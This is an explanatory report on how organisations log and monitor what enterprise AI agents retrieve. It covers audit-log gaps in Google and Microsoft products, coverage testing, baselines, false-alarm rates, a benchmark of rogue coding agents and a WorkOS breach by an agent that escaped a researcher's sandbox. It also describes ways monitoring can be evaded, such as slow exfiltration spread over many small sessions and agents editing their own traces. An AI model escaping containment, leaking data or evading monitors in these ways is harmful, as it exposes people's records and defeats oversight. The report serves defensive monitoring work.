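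Google Workspace splits the evidence between several logs. When its assistant Gemini reads a set of files to answer a question, the log for Drive, its document store, records one "item content accessed" event for each file (Google, 2024). Google's *Drive log events* lists the user, application, document and document labels among the details available. Gemini has its own log, but the fields in Google's *Gemini in Workspace Apps Activity Events* cover only what the user did and where, such as summarising a file in Docs, and don't identify the file. To find which documents Gemini read for a question, a reviewer has to match the two logs by user and time, which becomes guesswork when someone asks several questions in a minute.

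The Drive log could mislead a reviewer because Google logs Gemini's access as "item content accessed" only when the content is outside the file the user has open in the browser. If a manager opens a salary file and asks Gemini to summarise it, the log will not contain that event, though her own viewing of the file should appear.

Google has added coverage one product at a time. Google's *Updates to Gmail log events* (2025) announced an equivalent event for Gmail messages, and its *Introducing comprehensive audit logs for Gemini Notebook in the Workspace Admin console* (2026) announced full logs for Gemini Notebook, a research tool. Workspace Studio lets employees build automated "flows". Since August 2026, Drive and Gmail events for a flow's actions have included the flow's identifier and owner, according to Google's *New enterprise security controls for Workspace Studio enable expanded collaboration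 use cases* (2026). For now this applies only to new flows, so events from older flows still lack these details.

Administrators can choose whether colleagues see a flow's actions under the flow's name or its owner's. *Defend against agentic risks with multi-layered protections in Google Workspace Studio* (Quinney, 2026) says the audit log shows both the flow and the user whose authority it used, whichever name colleagues see. That is the right design, because a display setting should not remove evidence from the log.

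HR systems and ledgers need the most detailed logs, because their fields vary so much in sensitivity. An organisation that runs Workday or a similar product can use a single retrieval to check what its configuration logs. Someone asks the agent for one employee's leave balance, and the system's administrator then looks for the log entry. The entry should identify the employee, the fields, the user and the agent. If it shows only that a manager's account ran a leave query, the organisation has to record the missing items elsewhere.

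### Where to record

An organization can record what an agent retrieves in three places. The first is the source system, which holds the records. The second is a gateway, which is software placed between an agent and its tools so that each tool call passes through it. The third is the agent's own trace, the step-by-step record that its software keeps of prompts, model outputs and tool calls.

| Place | What it captures best | What it misses |
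|---|---|---|
| Source system | Records released to the agent, or to anyone else using its credentials | The question behind the query, often the agent or the user, and what happened to the data next |
| Gateway | The exact request and response for each tool call | Calls that go around it, and fields that a connector discarded earlier |
| Agent's own trace | The user's question, the steps taken and the answer | Whatever the agent's software doesn't write down, and queries by someone who has stolen the credentials |

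The three logs can differ for the same request even when each is correct. Suppose the HR system returns all 40 fields for each of the manager's twelve employees, and the connector discards 37 of them before the data reaches the gateway. The HR system's log shows 480 values going out, the gateway's log shows 36, and the trace ends with a single total of 143 days. Only the HR system's log shows that the connector is fetching bank details to answer a question about leave.

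The delay a gateway adds is too small to justify doing without one. Aegis, a gateway tested by Nian and colleagues, checks each tool call before it runs and records the tool, the full request, the output, the time and the decision. Across 1,000 calls, it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of the delays were no longer than 23.1 milliseconds. A language model typically takes one to thirty seconds to respond. Aegis recorded which agent made each call but not the whole chain of people and agents behind it. A bigger limitation is that a gateway covers only the agents someone has connected to it, which tends to exclude the ones employees built for themselves.

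A trace is the best source for the user's question and the agent's intermediate steps. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers record inputs, tool calls and their parameters, outputs, and the agent's reasoning, including plans it rejected. The model generates this reasoning, so an investigator should treat it as a lead and check it against what the source system released. Traces can also be short-lived or hard to extract. Salesforce's *Export Agentforce Session Tracing Data (Beta)* describes how to export every step of a session with the company's agents, but an administrator has to turn on data collection first, and the export covers only sessions that began in the previous 72 hours.

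If the agent can edit its own trace, the trace is weak evidence against it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes that NIST's cybersecurity centre has called for logs that agent systems cannot tamper with. At a minimum, the agent's identity should not have permission to change or delete log entries.

Nian and colleagues describe increasingly strong protections for logs. In an append-only log, nobody can delete or reorder entries. In a hash-chained log, each entry also includes a hash of the one before it. Someone who alters entry 50 changes its hash, which then no longer matches the copy stored in entry 51. A person with control of the whole log could recalculate every later hash, so the strongest version adds digital signatures that an outsider can verify. Only two of the existing approaches the paper surveys had any protection of this kind.

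For HR and financial data, the organisation should start with the source system's log, because it also covers queries that didn't come from the agent. It can then add a gateway or a trace to identify the user and the task, using the same session number in both logs. If comparing the logs shows that the HR system released records to the agent's account but the trace has no matching session, either the trace is incomplete or someone else is using the account. Where several agents work together, the Singapore Consensus makes the operator of the software that coordinates them responsible for keeping their logs consistent.

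### Entries that never appeared

Tamper protection cannot help if the system never writes the entry. On 17 August 2025 Microsoft fixed a fault in Microsoft 365 Copilot that had allowed some file access without an audit entry. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218*, which rests on a single report, says that the security researcher Zack Korman disclosed the fault, and that Microsoft rated it "important" and chose not to notify customers. *AI assistant*, an article from the German technology news site Heise, also reports that Microsoft did not inform those affected, and adds that the company had known of the fault for months. The database dates the incident to 4 July, so it is unclear how long the fault lasted.

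Customers can't recover the missing log entries, so for the period before the fix, Copilot may have read a file even if the log has no entry for it. A company that relied on the log that summer to tell an employee "nobody opened your file" may have been wrong, and without a notice from Microsoft it had no reason to check again.

In the other case, Datadog's *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) reports that in late August 2025 four kinds of Copilot Studio event were missing from the log, although Microsoft's documentation listed them. These events recorded changes that people made to agents, not the agents' reading of files. Microsoft reproduced the problem, and by October all four were appearing. In November, Datadog found that two of them had become unreliable again. Microsoft said in March 2026 that its engineers could not reproduce this, but Datadog was still seeing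 it.

Datadog sells monitoring software, so it benefits when customers worry about gaps in their logs. But Microsoft confirmed the original finding, and the dispute is only about the relapse. These missing records also make the log of retrievals less useful, because a reviewer trying to work out why an agent read something needs to know how the agent was set up that day.

Makers also deliberately leave some activity out of their logs. Microsoft states that it does not log some of the channels through which people use Copilot Studio agents. Google logs most Drive events only for files whose owners have a supported edition of Workspace. Administrators can find these gaps in the documentation, but they have to test the logging to discover faults.

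### Testing whether the log is complete

A tester can check whether the log is complete by prompting the agent to retrieve information and counting how many of the retrievals were logged. This requires proof of each retrieval from a source other than the log. One way to get it is to create 200 harmless files or records, each with a different invented value, such as a budget of £48,317 for a project that doesn't exist. The tester then asks the agent about each one. If the answer contains the right figure, the agent must have retrieved it.

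The tester then waits, because entries can arrive late. Datadog allowed 24 hours before it treated an event as missing. After the wait, the tester looks for each of the 200 items by its ID instead of counting entries. One action in Copilot Studio can create several entries, so 200 entries might represent only 100 retrievals.

Suppose 188 of the 200 appear. Coverage, which Nian and colleagues call the action coverage rate, is the share of relevant actions that the log contains:

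coverage = 188 ÷ 200 = 94%

Another 200 retrievals would probably give a slightly different figure, so the result needs a margin of error. Wilson's formula for a 95% interval works well for percentages close to 100:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.94, n = 200 and z = 1.96, the interval runs from 89.8% to 96.5%, or about 90% to 97%. For an agent that makes 50,000 retrievals a month, that means between 1,700 and 5,100 of them are missing from this log. Even if all 200 appear, the tester can say with 95% confidence only that coverage is at least 98.5%.

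The interval assumes that the test resembles the agent's normal work and that entries go missing at random. Logging faults are usually not random, so the tester should spread the retrievals across the systems, file types and applications that the agent uses, and check where the missing entries fall. If the test used 40 items from each of five sources and all 12 missing entries came from the same source, measured coverage would be 70% for that source (28 out of 40, with an interval of roughly 55% to 82%) and 100% for each of the others. The 94% average would not match the coverage of any source.

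A log entry can also be too incomplete to be useful. For each of the 188 entries that appeared, the tester should check what share of the required items it contains, which Nian and colleagues call record fidelity. If the organisation requires eight items and a typical entry has six, fidelity is 75%. It also matters which items are missing. Missing labels are inconvenient, but someone can look them up if nobody has changed them. If the user is missing, nobody can tell from the log who saw a salary.

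The organisation should repeat the test after every update to the agent, the connector or the logging system, and on a schedule in between, because vendors change their services without telling customers. Copilot Studio would have passed a test of the four events in October 2025 and failed the same test a month later. When a source scores badly, the agent's owner can cut off the agent's access to that source until the entries appear. If the source holds salaries or bank details, this is usually better than letting the agent keep reading it without a record.

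## Recognising excessive access

Identifying excessive access requires comparing log entries with each agent's task, even when the log is complete. An organisation whose agents run 50,000 sessions a day (a session is one conversation or one run of a scheduled job) can do this by hand for only a tiny sample. It therefore uses signals, which are measurements from the log that tend to change when an agent reads too much.

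### Signals in the log

| Signal | Example worth checking | Possible harmless cause |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct records | A leave assistant reads 400 employees' records in one session | A director wants a leave report for the whole division |
| Breadth | One team leader's session covers nine departments | The company is reorganising |
| Sensitivity | Restricted fields rise from 2% of an agent's reads to 30% | Staff are choosing their health insurance this week |
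| Unrelated fields | An agent reads bank details to answer a question about leave | The task statement is out of date |
| Refused requests | The HR system refuses 40 salary queries in a row | An administrator tightened a permission that morning |
| Timing | An assistant for office staff runs queries at 3 a.m. | The user is travelling |
| First access to a system | An invoice agent opens the personnel system | The agent's owner has just given it a new task |

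The most direct sign of excessive access is that an agent reads fields unrelated to its task. If a leave assistant also reads the sickness absences of the manager's twelve employees, every count in the table looks normal, and only the field names show that it read too much. The other signals are indirect, but they still work when a log omits the fields or nobody has written a precise task statement.

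The number of records should be a count of different people or customers, not of queries. An agent can open the same record 50 times, or retrieve 4,000 records with a single query.

Refused access requests need careful handling because they are common and expose no data. Microsoft's *Insider risk management policy templates* warns that giving access denials a high alert level makes truly risky behaviour harder to evaluate. What the agent does after a refusal is often more informative. If the HR system refuses a salary query and the agent then finds the same salaries in a spreadsheet in the document store, that read warrants an alert even though it succeeded and involved only one file.

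Software can also check for unusual combinations of signals. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) describes a system that summarises each identity's activity every hour, including the number of events, refusals and destinations, and the share of activity outside working hours. It then applies an Isolation Forest, an algorithm that repeatedly splits the data at random and flags points that take only a few splits to separate from the rest. The system also checks the order of events, so it could flag an agent that normally opens a single record after a search but suddenly exports a report instead.

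Combining signals could help detect slow, careful misuse. *Detecting Security Threats from Logon Data* (2026) gives the example of an account whose measurements each deviate only slightly from their usual values but stand out in combination. The paper presents this as an illustration, not a test result.

An organisation needs a standard as well as a signal to judge whether an agent that read 400 records read too many. The standard can be a fixed rule, the agent's past behaviour, the behaviour of similar agents, or a requirement that each access have a reason.

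### Fixed rules

A fixed rule needs no access history, so it works from an agent's first day. One good rule is "The leave assistant must not read bank details", because any violation is excessive by the organisation's own definition and the alert needs no further explanation. Another is that no agent may open a canary record, which is a false record planted so that any access to it raises an alarm.

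Rules about quantity are harder to write. If the limit is 60 employee records per session, a manager with 75 staff will trigger an alert every time she asks about her whole team, while someone who knows the limit can stop at 59. These rules work best when the task itself limits how many records the agent needs. An assistant that tells employees about their own leave should read one person's record per session, so reading a second person's record is worth an alert.

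Limits designed for people also work poorly for agents. Microsoft's example of how its insider-risk software scores activity uses thresholds of 10, 20 and 30 SharePoint events a day for low, medium and high impact. An agent that normally opens 40 files per session would pass the highest threshold during its first session of the day.

### The agent's own baseline

A baseline describes an agent's usual access, so software can measure how far a new session departs from it. Suppose an HR agent read 25, 30, 35, 40, 45, 50 and 400 employee records in its last seven sessions. A real baseline would use several weeks of sessions, but seven are enough to show the arithmetic.

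The median, or middle value, is 40. The distances from 40 are 15, 10, 5, 0, 5, 10 and 360, and the median of these distances is 10. Statisticians call this the median absolute deviation. A robust score then measures how unusual a session is:

robust score = (records in the session − median) ÷ (1.4826 × median absolute deviation)

The factor 1.4826 makes the score comparable to a number of standard deviations when the data follow a bell curve. For the session with 400 records:

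(400 − 40) ÷ (1.4826 × 10) ≈ 24

A common cut-off is 3.5, which this agent reaches at about 92 records. The session with 400 is far beyond it.

The more familiar method, which uses the mean and standard deviation, would probably miss this session. The seven values have a mean of about 89 and a standard deviation of about 137, so 400 is only 2.3 standard deviations above the mean. The extreme session inflates the mean and standard deviation that the software measures it against, but it barely changes medians.

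If the same agent prepares the monthly payroll for 12,000 employees, that session scores about 807, even though it is legitimate. Each task should therefore have its own baseline, so that this month's payroll run is compared with earlier ones. Exempting the agent's account from alerts would be a mistake, because anyone who stole its access token would also be exempt. Any exemption should cover only the registered payroll job, on its scheduled date, with its usual fields and roughly the expected number of employees.

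The software can also miss excessive access if it scores each session separately. A session that reads 45 records scores about 0.3, which is too low to trigger an alert. But 300 such sessions make 13,500 reads, enough to cover all 12,000 employees, so someone could copy the whole personnel database without being detected.

To catch excessive access that builds up over many requests, the organisation has to keep running totals, such as the number of different employees whose records each user has accessed through any agent in the past 30 days. A manager who asks about the same team of twelve every day will have a total of twelve at the end of the month, while someone working through the personnel database will have a total in the thousands.

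The formula also fails for agents that read the same number of records in most sessions. If a leave assistant reads exactly one record in more than half of its sessions, the median absolute deviation is zero, and calculating the score would mean dividing by zero. A fixed limit of one record is better for such an agent anyway.

### When the task or the model changes

*Fortifying the Agentic Web* (2025) argues that programmed objectives make agents more predictable than people in some respects, but that legitimate adaptation is hard to tell from malicious compromise. Comparing an agent with its baseline shows only that its behaviour has changed, which can happen for many ordinary reasons.

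A new task is the simplest explanation for a sudden rise in alerts. If the HR agent's owner lets it answer questions about parental leave, the agent will start to read fields it has never read before, which will trigger many alerts in the first week. The owner can prevent most of them by updating the task statement before the launch and starting a separate baseline for the new task.

A model update is harder to handle because the task stays the same. The new model may search more widely before it answers, or fetch a whole department's records where the old one fetched one team's. Zhang and colleagues found large differences of this kind between models. If a typical session grows from 40 records to 100, it scores about 4 against the old baseline, and most sessions trigger an alert.

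The alerts are then correct in a sense, because the agent is reading more. But the team may switch them off, or the software may update its baseline automatically. With a rolling window of 30 days, the median moves to the new level after roughly two weeks and the alerts stop, although nobody has decided that the agent needs 100 records. *From Noise to Signal* (2026) lists this kind of normalisation among the weaknesses of methods that learn from past data. It also notes that many automated programs on a network are designed to run quietly and steadily, so they never deviate sharply. For the same reason, comparing an agent with its own baseline will not reveal that it has read too much since its first day.

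Ideally, the organisation tests an agent update before release by giving the old and new versions the same few dozen typical questions, using the same records, and comparing what each reads. If the new version reads more but answers no better, the agent's owner can narrow its permissions or reject the update. If the owner accepts the increase, the new version gets its own baseline, and fixed rules cover it until there is enough history to set one.

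### Comparison with similar agents

Comparing an agent with others that do the same job can reveal a problem that was there from the start. Suppose a company runs the same leave assistant in 20 regional offices. Nineteen of the assistants read a median of about 12 records per session, and the other reads 90. That assistant's history looks stable, but the difference from the others suggests a badly configured connector or an office that uses the assistant for something else.

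Comparing an agent's access with that of its peers is useful only if the peer group is well chosen. Microsoft's insider-risk software groups people by their place in the organisation's hierarchy, job title and access to shared SharePoint resources, so it compares a salesperson who emails many customers with other salespeople. Those criteria make little sense for agents, which are better grouped by task statement, data source and type of user.

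Hospitals have tried a related approach. *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection* (2026), a review of research on health records, describes a 2014 study by Menon and colleagues that used collaborative filtering, the technique behind many product recommendations. The method modelled which patients' records each user usually opened and compared their behaviour with that of similar users.

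Peer comparison has two gaps. Many companies have only one payroll agent, so there is nothing to compare it with. And if a company's 20 leave-request assistants all receive the same faulty update, they will all read too much and none will stand out.

Grouping the log by user as well as by agent can reveal excessive access spread across several agents. If a user asks five different agents for 30 salaries each, her requests may look normal in each agent's log entries, but her total of 150 would be unusual for anyone in her job.

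### A reason for each access

Baselines and peer groups identify unusual access, which isn't the same as unnecessary access. Another approach is to check whether the organisation's records contain a reason for each read.

One way to recognise excessive access comes from hospitals, which had this problem long before anyone used AI agents. A hospital can't restrict patient records too tightly, because refusing access could interfere with treatment, and some staff change departments as often as once a week. Hospitals therefore tend to allow wide access, keep a log and look for misuse afterwards. *Explanation-Based Auditing* (Fabbri and LeFevre, 2011) observed that the reason for most accesses is already in the hospital's database.

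If Alice has an appointment with Dr Dave, the appointment explains why he opened her record. The software checks for this with a query that starts from the patient in the log entry, passes through the table of appointments and ends at the user in the same entry. If the query finds such a path, the access is explained, and the software can turn the explanation into a sentence Alice could read. If her only appointment was with another doctor and nothing connects that doctor to Dave, the access remains unexplained. One query of this kind, which Fabbri and LeFevre call an explanation template, can explain thousands of accesses.

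They tested the idea on a week of logs from the University of Michigan Health System, with about 4.5 million accesses by 12,000 users to the records of 124,000 patients. A handful of simple templates explained 90% of the accesses, either through an appointment, visit or document that linked the user to the patient, or through an earlier access by the same user.

The 90% figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because a user's earlier access to the same record was enough to explain most of the log. An earlier access is a poor reason, since it may itself have been snooping. The templates for appointments, visits and documents explained only about 11% of users' first accesses to a patient's record.

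Much of the gap was due to missing data. An appointment names the doctor but not the nurse who works with them. Fabbri and LeFevre therefore used six days of the log to find groups of users who opened the same patients' records. One group clearly matched the cancer centre, and another matched psychiatric care and included medical students working there that week. When an appointment with one member of a group also counted as an explanation for access by the others, the templates explained over 94% of all accesses on the seventh day.

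Looser explanations also make more improper access look legitimate. To measure this, the researchers mixed the real log with an equal number of fake accesses, each pairing a random user with a random patient. With more of the hospital's data added, templates that required a direct link explained 34% of real first accesses on the seventh day and few of the fakes. Longer templates that used the groups explained 73% of those real accesses, but also more of the fakes.

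Random pairs of staff and patients are an easy test of whether a system can recognise excessive access. If a nurse opened the record of a colleague being treated on her own ward out of curiosity, the database would still contain a plausible explanation for the access, as it would for anyone else in her group.

In a hospital, even a small share of unexplained accesses takes a lot of work to review. If 6% of a week's accesses had no explanation, there would be about 270,000 to check. The departments with the most unexplained accesses included anaesthesiology and a nursing team that helps with intravenous lines throughout the hospital, which suggests unrecorded reasons rather than misuse.

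Fabbri later turned the research into a company, Maize Analytics. Internet2's *Analysis and Tools for Auditing Insider Accesses* (2017), a one-page pitch for the product, says the software will filter out 95% to 99% of accesses and rank the rest by how suspicious they are. Those percentages indicate how much review work the software saves but don't measure how much misuse it catches. The review of health-record research lists the lack of validated metrics as a gap in this early work.

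The method suits AI agents rather well, because business systems contain many of the necessary links:

- A leave assistant may read an employee's record if the employee is the signed-in user or reports to that user.
- A support agent may read a customer's record if the session belongs to an open ticket from that customer.
- A payment agent may read a supplier's bank details if the supplier has an approved invoice awaiting payment.

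If a support agent working on one customer's ticket reads three customers' records, two of those reads are unexplained. Comparing read counts with a baseline would never catch this because the numbers are too small. The template should also list the fields that the reason covers, since a late delivery is a reason to read the customer's address but not her card details.

Fabbri and LeFevre decided against making doctors type a reason for every access because it would be a large burden. An agent can attach a ticket or invoice number to each query without that burden, but the reason still has to be checkable. Free text from the agent proves very little, because a language model can generate a plausible justification for almost any read. An agent with permission to open tickets could also create its own explanation, so the check should accept only tickets that a person or another system opened.

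This method works less well for open-ended work, such as the finance manager's question about travel costs, because no invoice or ticket determines which expense claims are relevant. For such work, the organisation has to rely on the outer boundary in the task statement and on the agent's baseline.

### Why most alerts can be false

Suppose an organisation's agents run 50,000 sessions a day and 5 of them involve serious excessive access. Its detector, the software that decides which sessions to flag, catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the others. That sounds accurate, but the daily result is:

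- real cases flagged: 5 × 0.90 = 4.5
- false alerts: 49,995 × 0.01 ≈ 500

Of about 504 alerts a day, 4 or 5 are real cases, which is less than 1%. At ten minutes each, checking them all takes 84 hours of work a day. In practice, people start closing alerts without reading them properly and miss the real cases.

For half the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to satisfy:

false-alarm rate = 4.5 ÷ 49,995 ≈ 0.009%

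The detector needs to cut its false alerts by a factor of about 110, to one in about 11,000 harmless sessions, while still catching as many real cases. Raising the alert threshold usually makes it miss more of them.

The share of alerts that are real depends heavily on how common real cases are. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that minor excessive access may be far more common than 5 in 50,000, though their tasks deliberately tempted the agents. If agents read an unnecessary field in 5% of sessions, there are 2,500 cases a day. The same detector would flag 2,250 of them along with about 475 harmless sessions, so 83% of its alerts would be real.

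The 2,250 cases most likely have a few shared causes, such as a connector that always fetches entire records. The organisation should correct each cause once rather than investigate the cases one at a time. Individual alerts make sense for rare and serious cases, and a weekly count by agent and field is enough for the common ones.

### Measurements on agents' records

Few published tests measure how well detectors work on agents' logs. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 studies, nine of them mainly about detecting abnormal behaviour. Only four of the nine methods could analyse an agent while it was still working. The survey groups the problems these methods look for into failed executions and safety risks, and has no separate category for reading too many records.

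The survey also distinguishes methods that learn patterns from past runs from those that use a language model to judge an agent's behaviour against its task. Some behaviour is abnormal only in relation to the task, as with the bank details of 300 people, but a monitor doesn't always have access to the task. *TraceAegis* (2025) describes a detector that uses only the inputs, outputs and order of tool calls. A gateway can collect these without access to the agent's prompts or reasoning, which makes the detector practical for agents from outside suppliers.

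Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026) provide some of the clearest numbers in *StepShield*, though they studied coding agents. They collected 127 incident patterns, partly from their own experience of monitoring agents, and used GPT-4o and Claude 3 to generate step-by-step records of agents at work. In the "rogue" records, the agent departs from its task at a known step, for instance by hiding passwords in data it sends out, while in the matching clean records it completes the same task faithfully.

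| Detector | Rogue runs caught | Clean runs wrongly flagged | Share of alerts that are real, if 8.1% of runs are rogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 847 fixed patterns | 86% | 78% | 8.9% |
| Language model as judge | 95.4% | 5.6% | 60% |

The fixed patterns caught most rogue runs only because they flagged nearly everything. Felicia and colleagues checked when each alert came and found that only 23% of the patterns' detections fell within three steps after the agent had gone wrong, about the same as random timing would achieve. More than three-quarters of the patterns' alerts came while the agent was still behaving properly.

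The model judge looks much better at a misbehaviour rate of 8.1%, which is high. If only 5 of 50,000 sessions were excessive, the same judge would flag nearly all 5, along with about 2,800 harmless sessions. The share of alerts that were correct would fall from 60% to 0.2%.

These results don't transfer directly to HR or finance. Data exfiltration was only one of six kinds of violation, none of the six was just reading too much, and the generated records are cleaner than real logs. The poor result for fixed patterns is also weak evidence about a rule such as "no bank details", which checks a named field instead of searching code for suspicious text. Buyers can still interpret such figures in the same way. They should ask a supplier for the false-alarm rate on harmless sessions, then use their own numbers to recalculate the share of alerts that would be real.

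### Reviewing alerts in stages

A team can reduce the number of alerts people have to review by passing them through several checks, starting with the cheapest to run. In the earlier example, the baseline produces about 504 alerts a day, of which 4.5 are real cases. A language model then compares each flagged session with the agent's task statement. If it performs as well as the judge in *StepShield*, it keeps 4.3 of the real cases and about 28 of the 500 false ones. That leaves about 32 alerts a day for a person to check, and roughly one in eight is real. At ten minutes each, checking them takes a little over five hours.

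The estimate is optimistic because it assumes the two checks make unrelated mistakes. The model sees only unusual sessions, so it will probably misjudge a larger share of them than it would of a random sample. The combined process also misses more real cases than the baseline alone, since an alert has to pass both checks. Software should therefore send the most serious alerts, such as one session reading a thousand people's bank details, straight to a person.

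The judge rarely needs the contents of the records. The task, the field names, the number of people and the result of each request are usually enough. Leaving out the contents avoids making another copy of the salaries and gives an attacker fewer chances to influence the judge through prompt injection.

Reviewers' decisions can improve the earlier checks. For example, if 200 of the false alerts come from one monthly report, its owner can register the report as a task with its own baseline. The team should give every exception an expiry date, because the report may change and the exception would then hide access it was not meant to cover.

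### Testing the detector with planted cases

The 90% detection rate in the example was an assumption. A real organisation can't calculate it from its alerts, because it doesn't know how many cases it missed. Random checks don't help much. If the detector misses an average of one case every two days and leaves 49,500 sessions unflagged each day, a reviewer who reads 1,000 of a day's unflagged sessions has about a 1% chance of finding a missed case.

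Seeded tests measure how often monitoring detects excessive access. A tester runs sessions in which an agent is made to read more than its task requires, using records of invented employees and customers, and counts how many sessions produce an alert. If 45 of 50 do, the measured detection rate is 90%. Wilson's formula, which also works for log coverage, gives a 95% confidence interval of about 79% to 96%.

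The planted cases should vary as real ones do, because fifty huge downloads would test only the easiest signal to detect. A more useful set includes a session that reads one forbidden field, a series of small sessions that together read the whole customer database, and an agent that tries the document store after the HR system has refused it access.

Some planted cases should go to the human reviewers, who should not know which cases are tests. If the software flags 45 of 50 planted cases and the reviewers dismiss 20 of those as harmless, the organisation's detection rate is 50%. The usual cause of these wrong dismissals is a workload that no one could handle carefully. The team should tell reviewers in advance that it runs such tests, and an incident manager should have the list of planted cases so that nobody reports a test as a real breach.

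Seeded tests measure only the kinds of misuse that someone thought to include. The team has to get the false-alarm rate from ordinary sessions, and can estimate it from the alerts that reviewers closed as harmless.

### Microsoft's Risky Agents policy

Microsoft sells a ready-made version of some of these checks. Its Insider Risk Management software originally scored employees' behaviour, and Microsoft's *Insider risk management for risky agents* (2025) announced its extension to AI agents. A policy called Risky Agents applies automatically to all of an organisation's agents in Copilot Studio and Azure AI Foundry, and creates an alert when an agent's activity exceeds the policy's thresholds. Administrators can adjust the policy, or delete it if they don't want to track agents.

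Microsoft says the policy's indicators cover five kinds of activity: risky prompts, responses with sensitive content, access to sensitive or priority SharePoint files, visits to risky websites, and the use of tools with sensitive information. These overlap with the sensitivity signal, but none compares what an agent read with what its task required, so an agent that reads 12,000 salaries to run payroll could look the same as one that reads them by mistake.

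Microsoft moved general availability from December 2025 to April 2026, although preview versions began to reach customers in December. Its product roadmap entry, *Insider risk management for agents* (2025), was still marked "in development" on 21 May 2026, with a new date in June.

Automatic coverage is narrower than the policy's name suggests.

| Agent or policy | What an administrator has to do |
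|---|---|
| Copilot Studio and Foundry agents, Risky Agents policy | Nothing to switch it on, but review the thresholds |
| Any agent, other insider-risk policies | Add the individual agent to the policy by hand |
| Any agent, policies on inappropriate messages | Include the relevant agents or AI applications explicitly |
| Agents from other companies | Find another way to score their risk |

Microsoft's *Configure agent-specific risk detection controls* describes the manual step, in which administrators create or edit a policy, choose the "Risky AI usage" template and add each agent on the page where they would normally add users. Agents do not inherit coverage from a broader policy, so a policy for "everyone in finance" may leave out the finance department's agents. For one messages template, administrators instead add the users whose conversations with Copilot they want to check.

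Microsoft said in November 2025 that agents from other companies appeared in its inventory but that risk levels applied only to Microsoft 365 Copilot, Copilot Studio and Foundry agents. The announcement of Risky Agents also mentions Agent 365, Microsoft's platform for managing agents, but names only Copilot Studio and Foundry when describing the automatic policy. An administrator with agents elsewhere should check each one.

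Under manually configured policies, the software starts to score an agent only after a triggering event, such as data exfiltration. If exfiltration is the only trigger, an agent that reads far too much but sends nothing outside the organisation may never receive a score. One of the indicators available in these policies includes serious alerts from DLP rules but excludes alerts from rules for Microsoft 365 Copilot. Microsoft says this exclusion is intentional.

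Microsoft can also suggest thresholds based on the previous ten days of users' activity. That period is too short for monthly work. If an administrator accepts the suggestions on the 20th and the payroll runs on the 28th, the ten days probably include no payroll run, and the next one will look like a serious anomaly. Any threshold should be based on at least one full cycle of the agent's work.

### How WorkOS discovered a bulk retrieval

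On 25 October 2026, an AI agent gained access to an internal tool at WorkOS, which makes sign-in and access-control software for other companies. On 30 October, the agent retrieved records in bulk. WorkOS's monitoring did not identify the activity until an employee noticed unusually high use of one of the connected systems, after the bulk retrieval had ended. Staff traced the queries to the tool and removed public access to it the same day.

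The agent belonged to a security researcher outside WorkOS. WorkOS's first notice, *October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), reported an "AI-assisted offensive security framework" and warned about the rise of attacks by AI agents. The researcher then came forward. According to WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), the agent had escaped from an isolated environment in which the researcher was running cybersecurity tests with a framework called ARTEX. An independent forensics firm checked the researcher's evidence against WorkOS's logs and confirmed the explanation. The researcher also said that the data had been deleted and shared with nobody, but WorkOS cites no independent check of that.

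Sales and support staff used the tool to look up customer accounts, so it combined data from several systems. The agent obtained names, email addresses, phone numbers, job titles, account histories and information about how customers used WorkOS products. It also obtained summaries and excerpts of sales calls, support discussions and Slack conversations with customers.

WorkOS identified four gaps in its controls:

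1. Anyone on the internet who found the tool's programming interface could send requests to it.
2. The interface accepted a weak, predictable credential that developers were supposed to use only on their own machines.
3. It had no limit on the rate of requests, so the agent could extract records quickly.
4. Monitoring did not detect the activity soon enough, although five days passed between the first access and the bulk retrieval.

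The company had already moved most of its internal tools to a platform with stronger controls, but not this one.

This access was unauthorised from the start, unlike that of an HR agent that reads too much while doing its job. But the signals are the same, and two of them were probably available. On 25 October, an unfamiliar source used an internal tool from outside the company. A fixed rule against that would have produced few false alarms, since only WorkOS's own staff had reason to use the tool.

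On 30 October, the number of queries to the customer database rose so much that a person noticed. The queries came through a tool that staff used routinely, so an alert for first access to the database might not have fired, but an alert for query volume above the tool's baseline very likely would have. Whether it would have fired in time depends on how often the software checked the volume. WorkOS does not say how long the bulk retrieval took, and a daily check could easily have come after the agent had finished.

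## Checking whether an agent passes on more than the task needs

An alert on query volume might have caught the bulk retrieval at WorkOS, but it would miss an agent that opens a single record and sends too much of it to someone else. Suppose a payroll officer asks an agent to email an outside auditor the date and amount of one employee's March payment. The agent is allowed to open the payroll record, and the auditor is allowed to have those two figures. If the email also contains the employee's bank account number, the agent has wrongly disclosed it without exceeding any permission.

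*AgentRaft* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces such disclosures to two features of agents. Tools tend to return broad sets of data so that they suit many tasks. The language model then chooses which data to pass to the next tool, and it often misjudges what should stay private. In one example, a user asks the agent app Pokee to email an auditor the payment date from a transaction log, and the agent sends the whole record, including the card number and security code.

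### A definition of over-exposure

Lin and colleagues define over-exposed data with a formula:

over-exposed data = (data sent − (data the user intended to send ∪ data the task needed)) ∩ data from the source

The symbol ∪ combines two sets, and ∩ keeps only what is in both. Suppose the agent's email to the auditor contains five fields from the payroll record:

| Field sent | Reason to send it | Over-exposed? |
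|---|---|---|
| Payment date | The user asked for it | No |
| Amount | The user asked for it | No |
| Employee number | The auditor needs it to match the payment to the ledger | No |
| Bank account | None | Yes |
| Tax number | None | Yes |

Two of the five fields are over-exposed. The last part of the formula restricts the result to data from the source. If the model invents a phone number and adds it to the email, that is an error but not over-exposure. Fields that the agent read but left out of the email don't count either, although reading them may have been excessive access.

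Lin and colleagues define a third party as anyone outside the user's side of the exchange who can see what the agent sends. That includes a coworker, so the same calculation can detect some internal exposure. A general consent clause in a product's terms of service doesn't make it acceptable to send more data.

The hardest part is deciding what the task needed. Lin and colleagues use a strict test: a field is necessary only if the agent could not fulfil the request without sending it. Whether the auditor needs the employee number depends on how the ledger is organised, and the request doesn't include that information. For regular transfers, the agent's owner should therefore list in the task statement the fields each recipient needs.

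### How AgentRaft tests an agent

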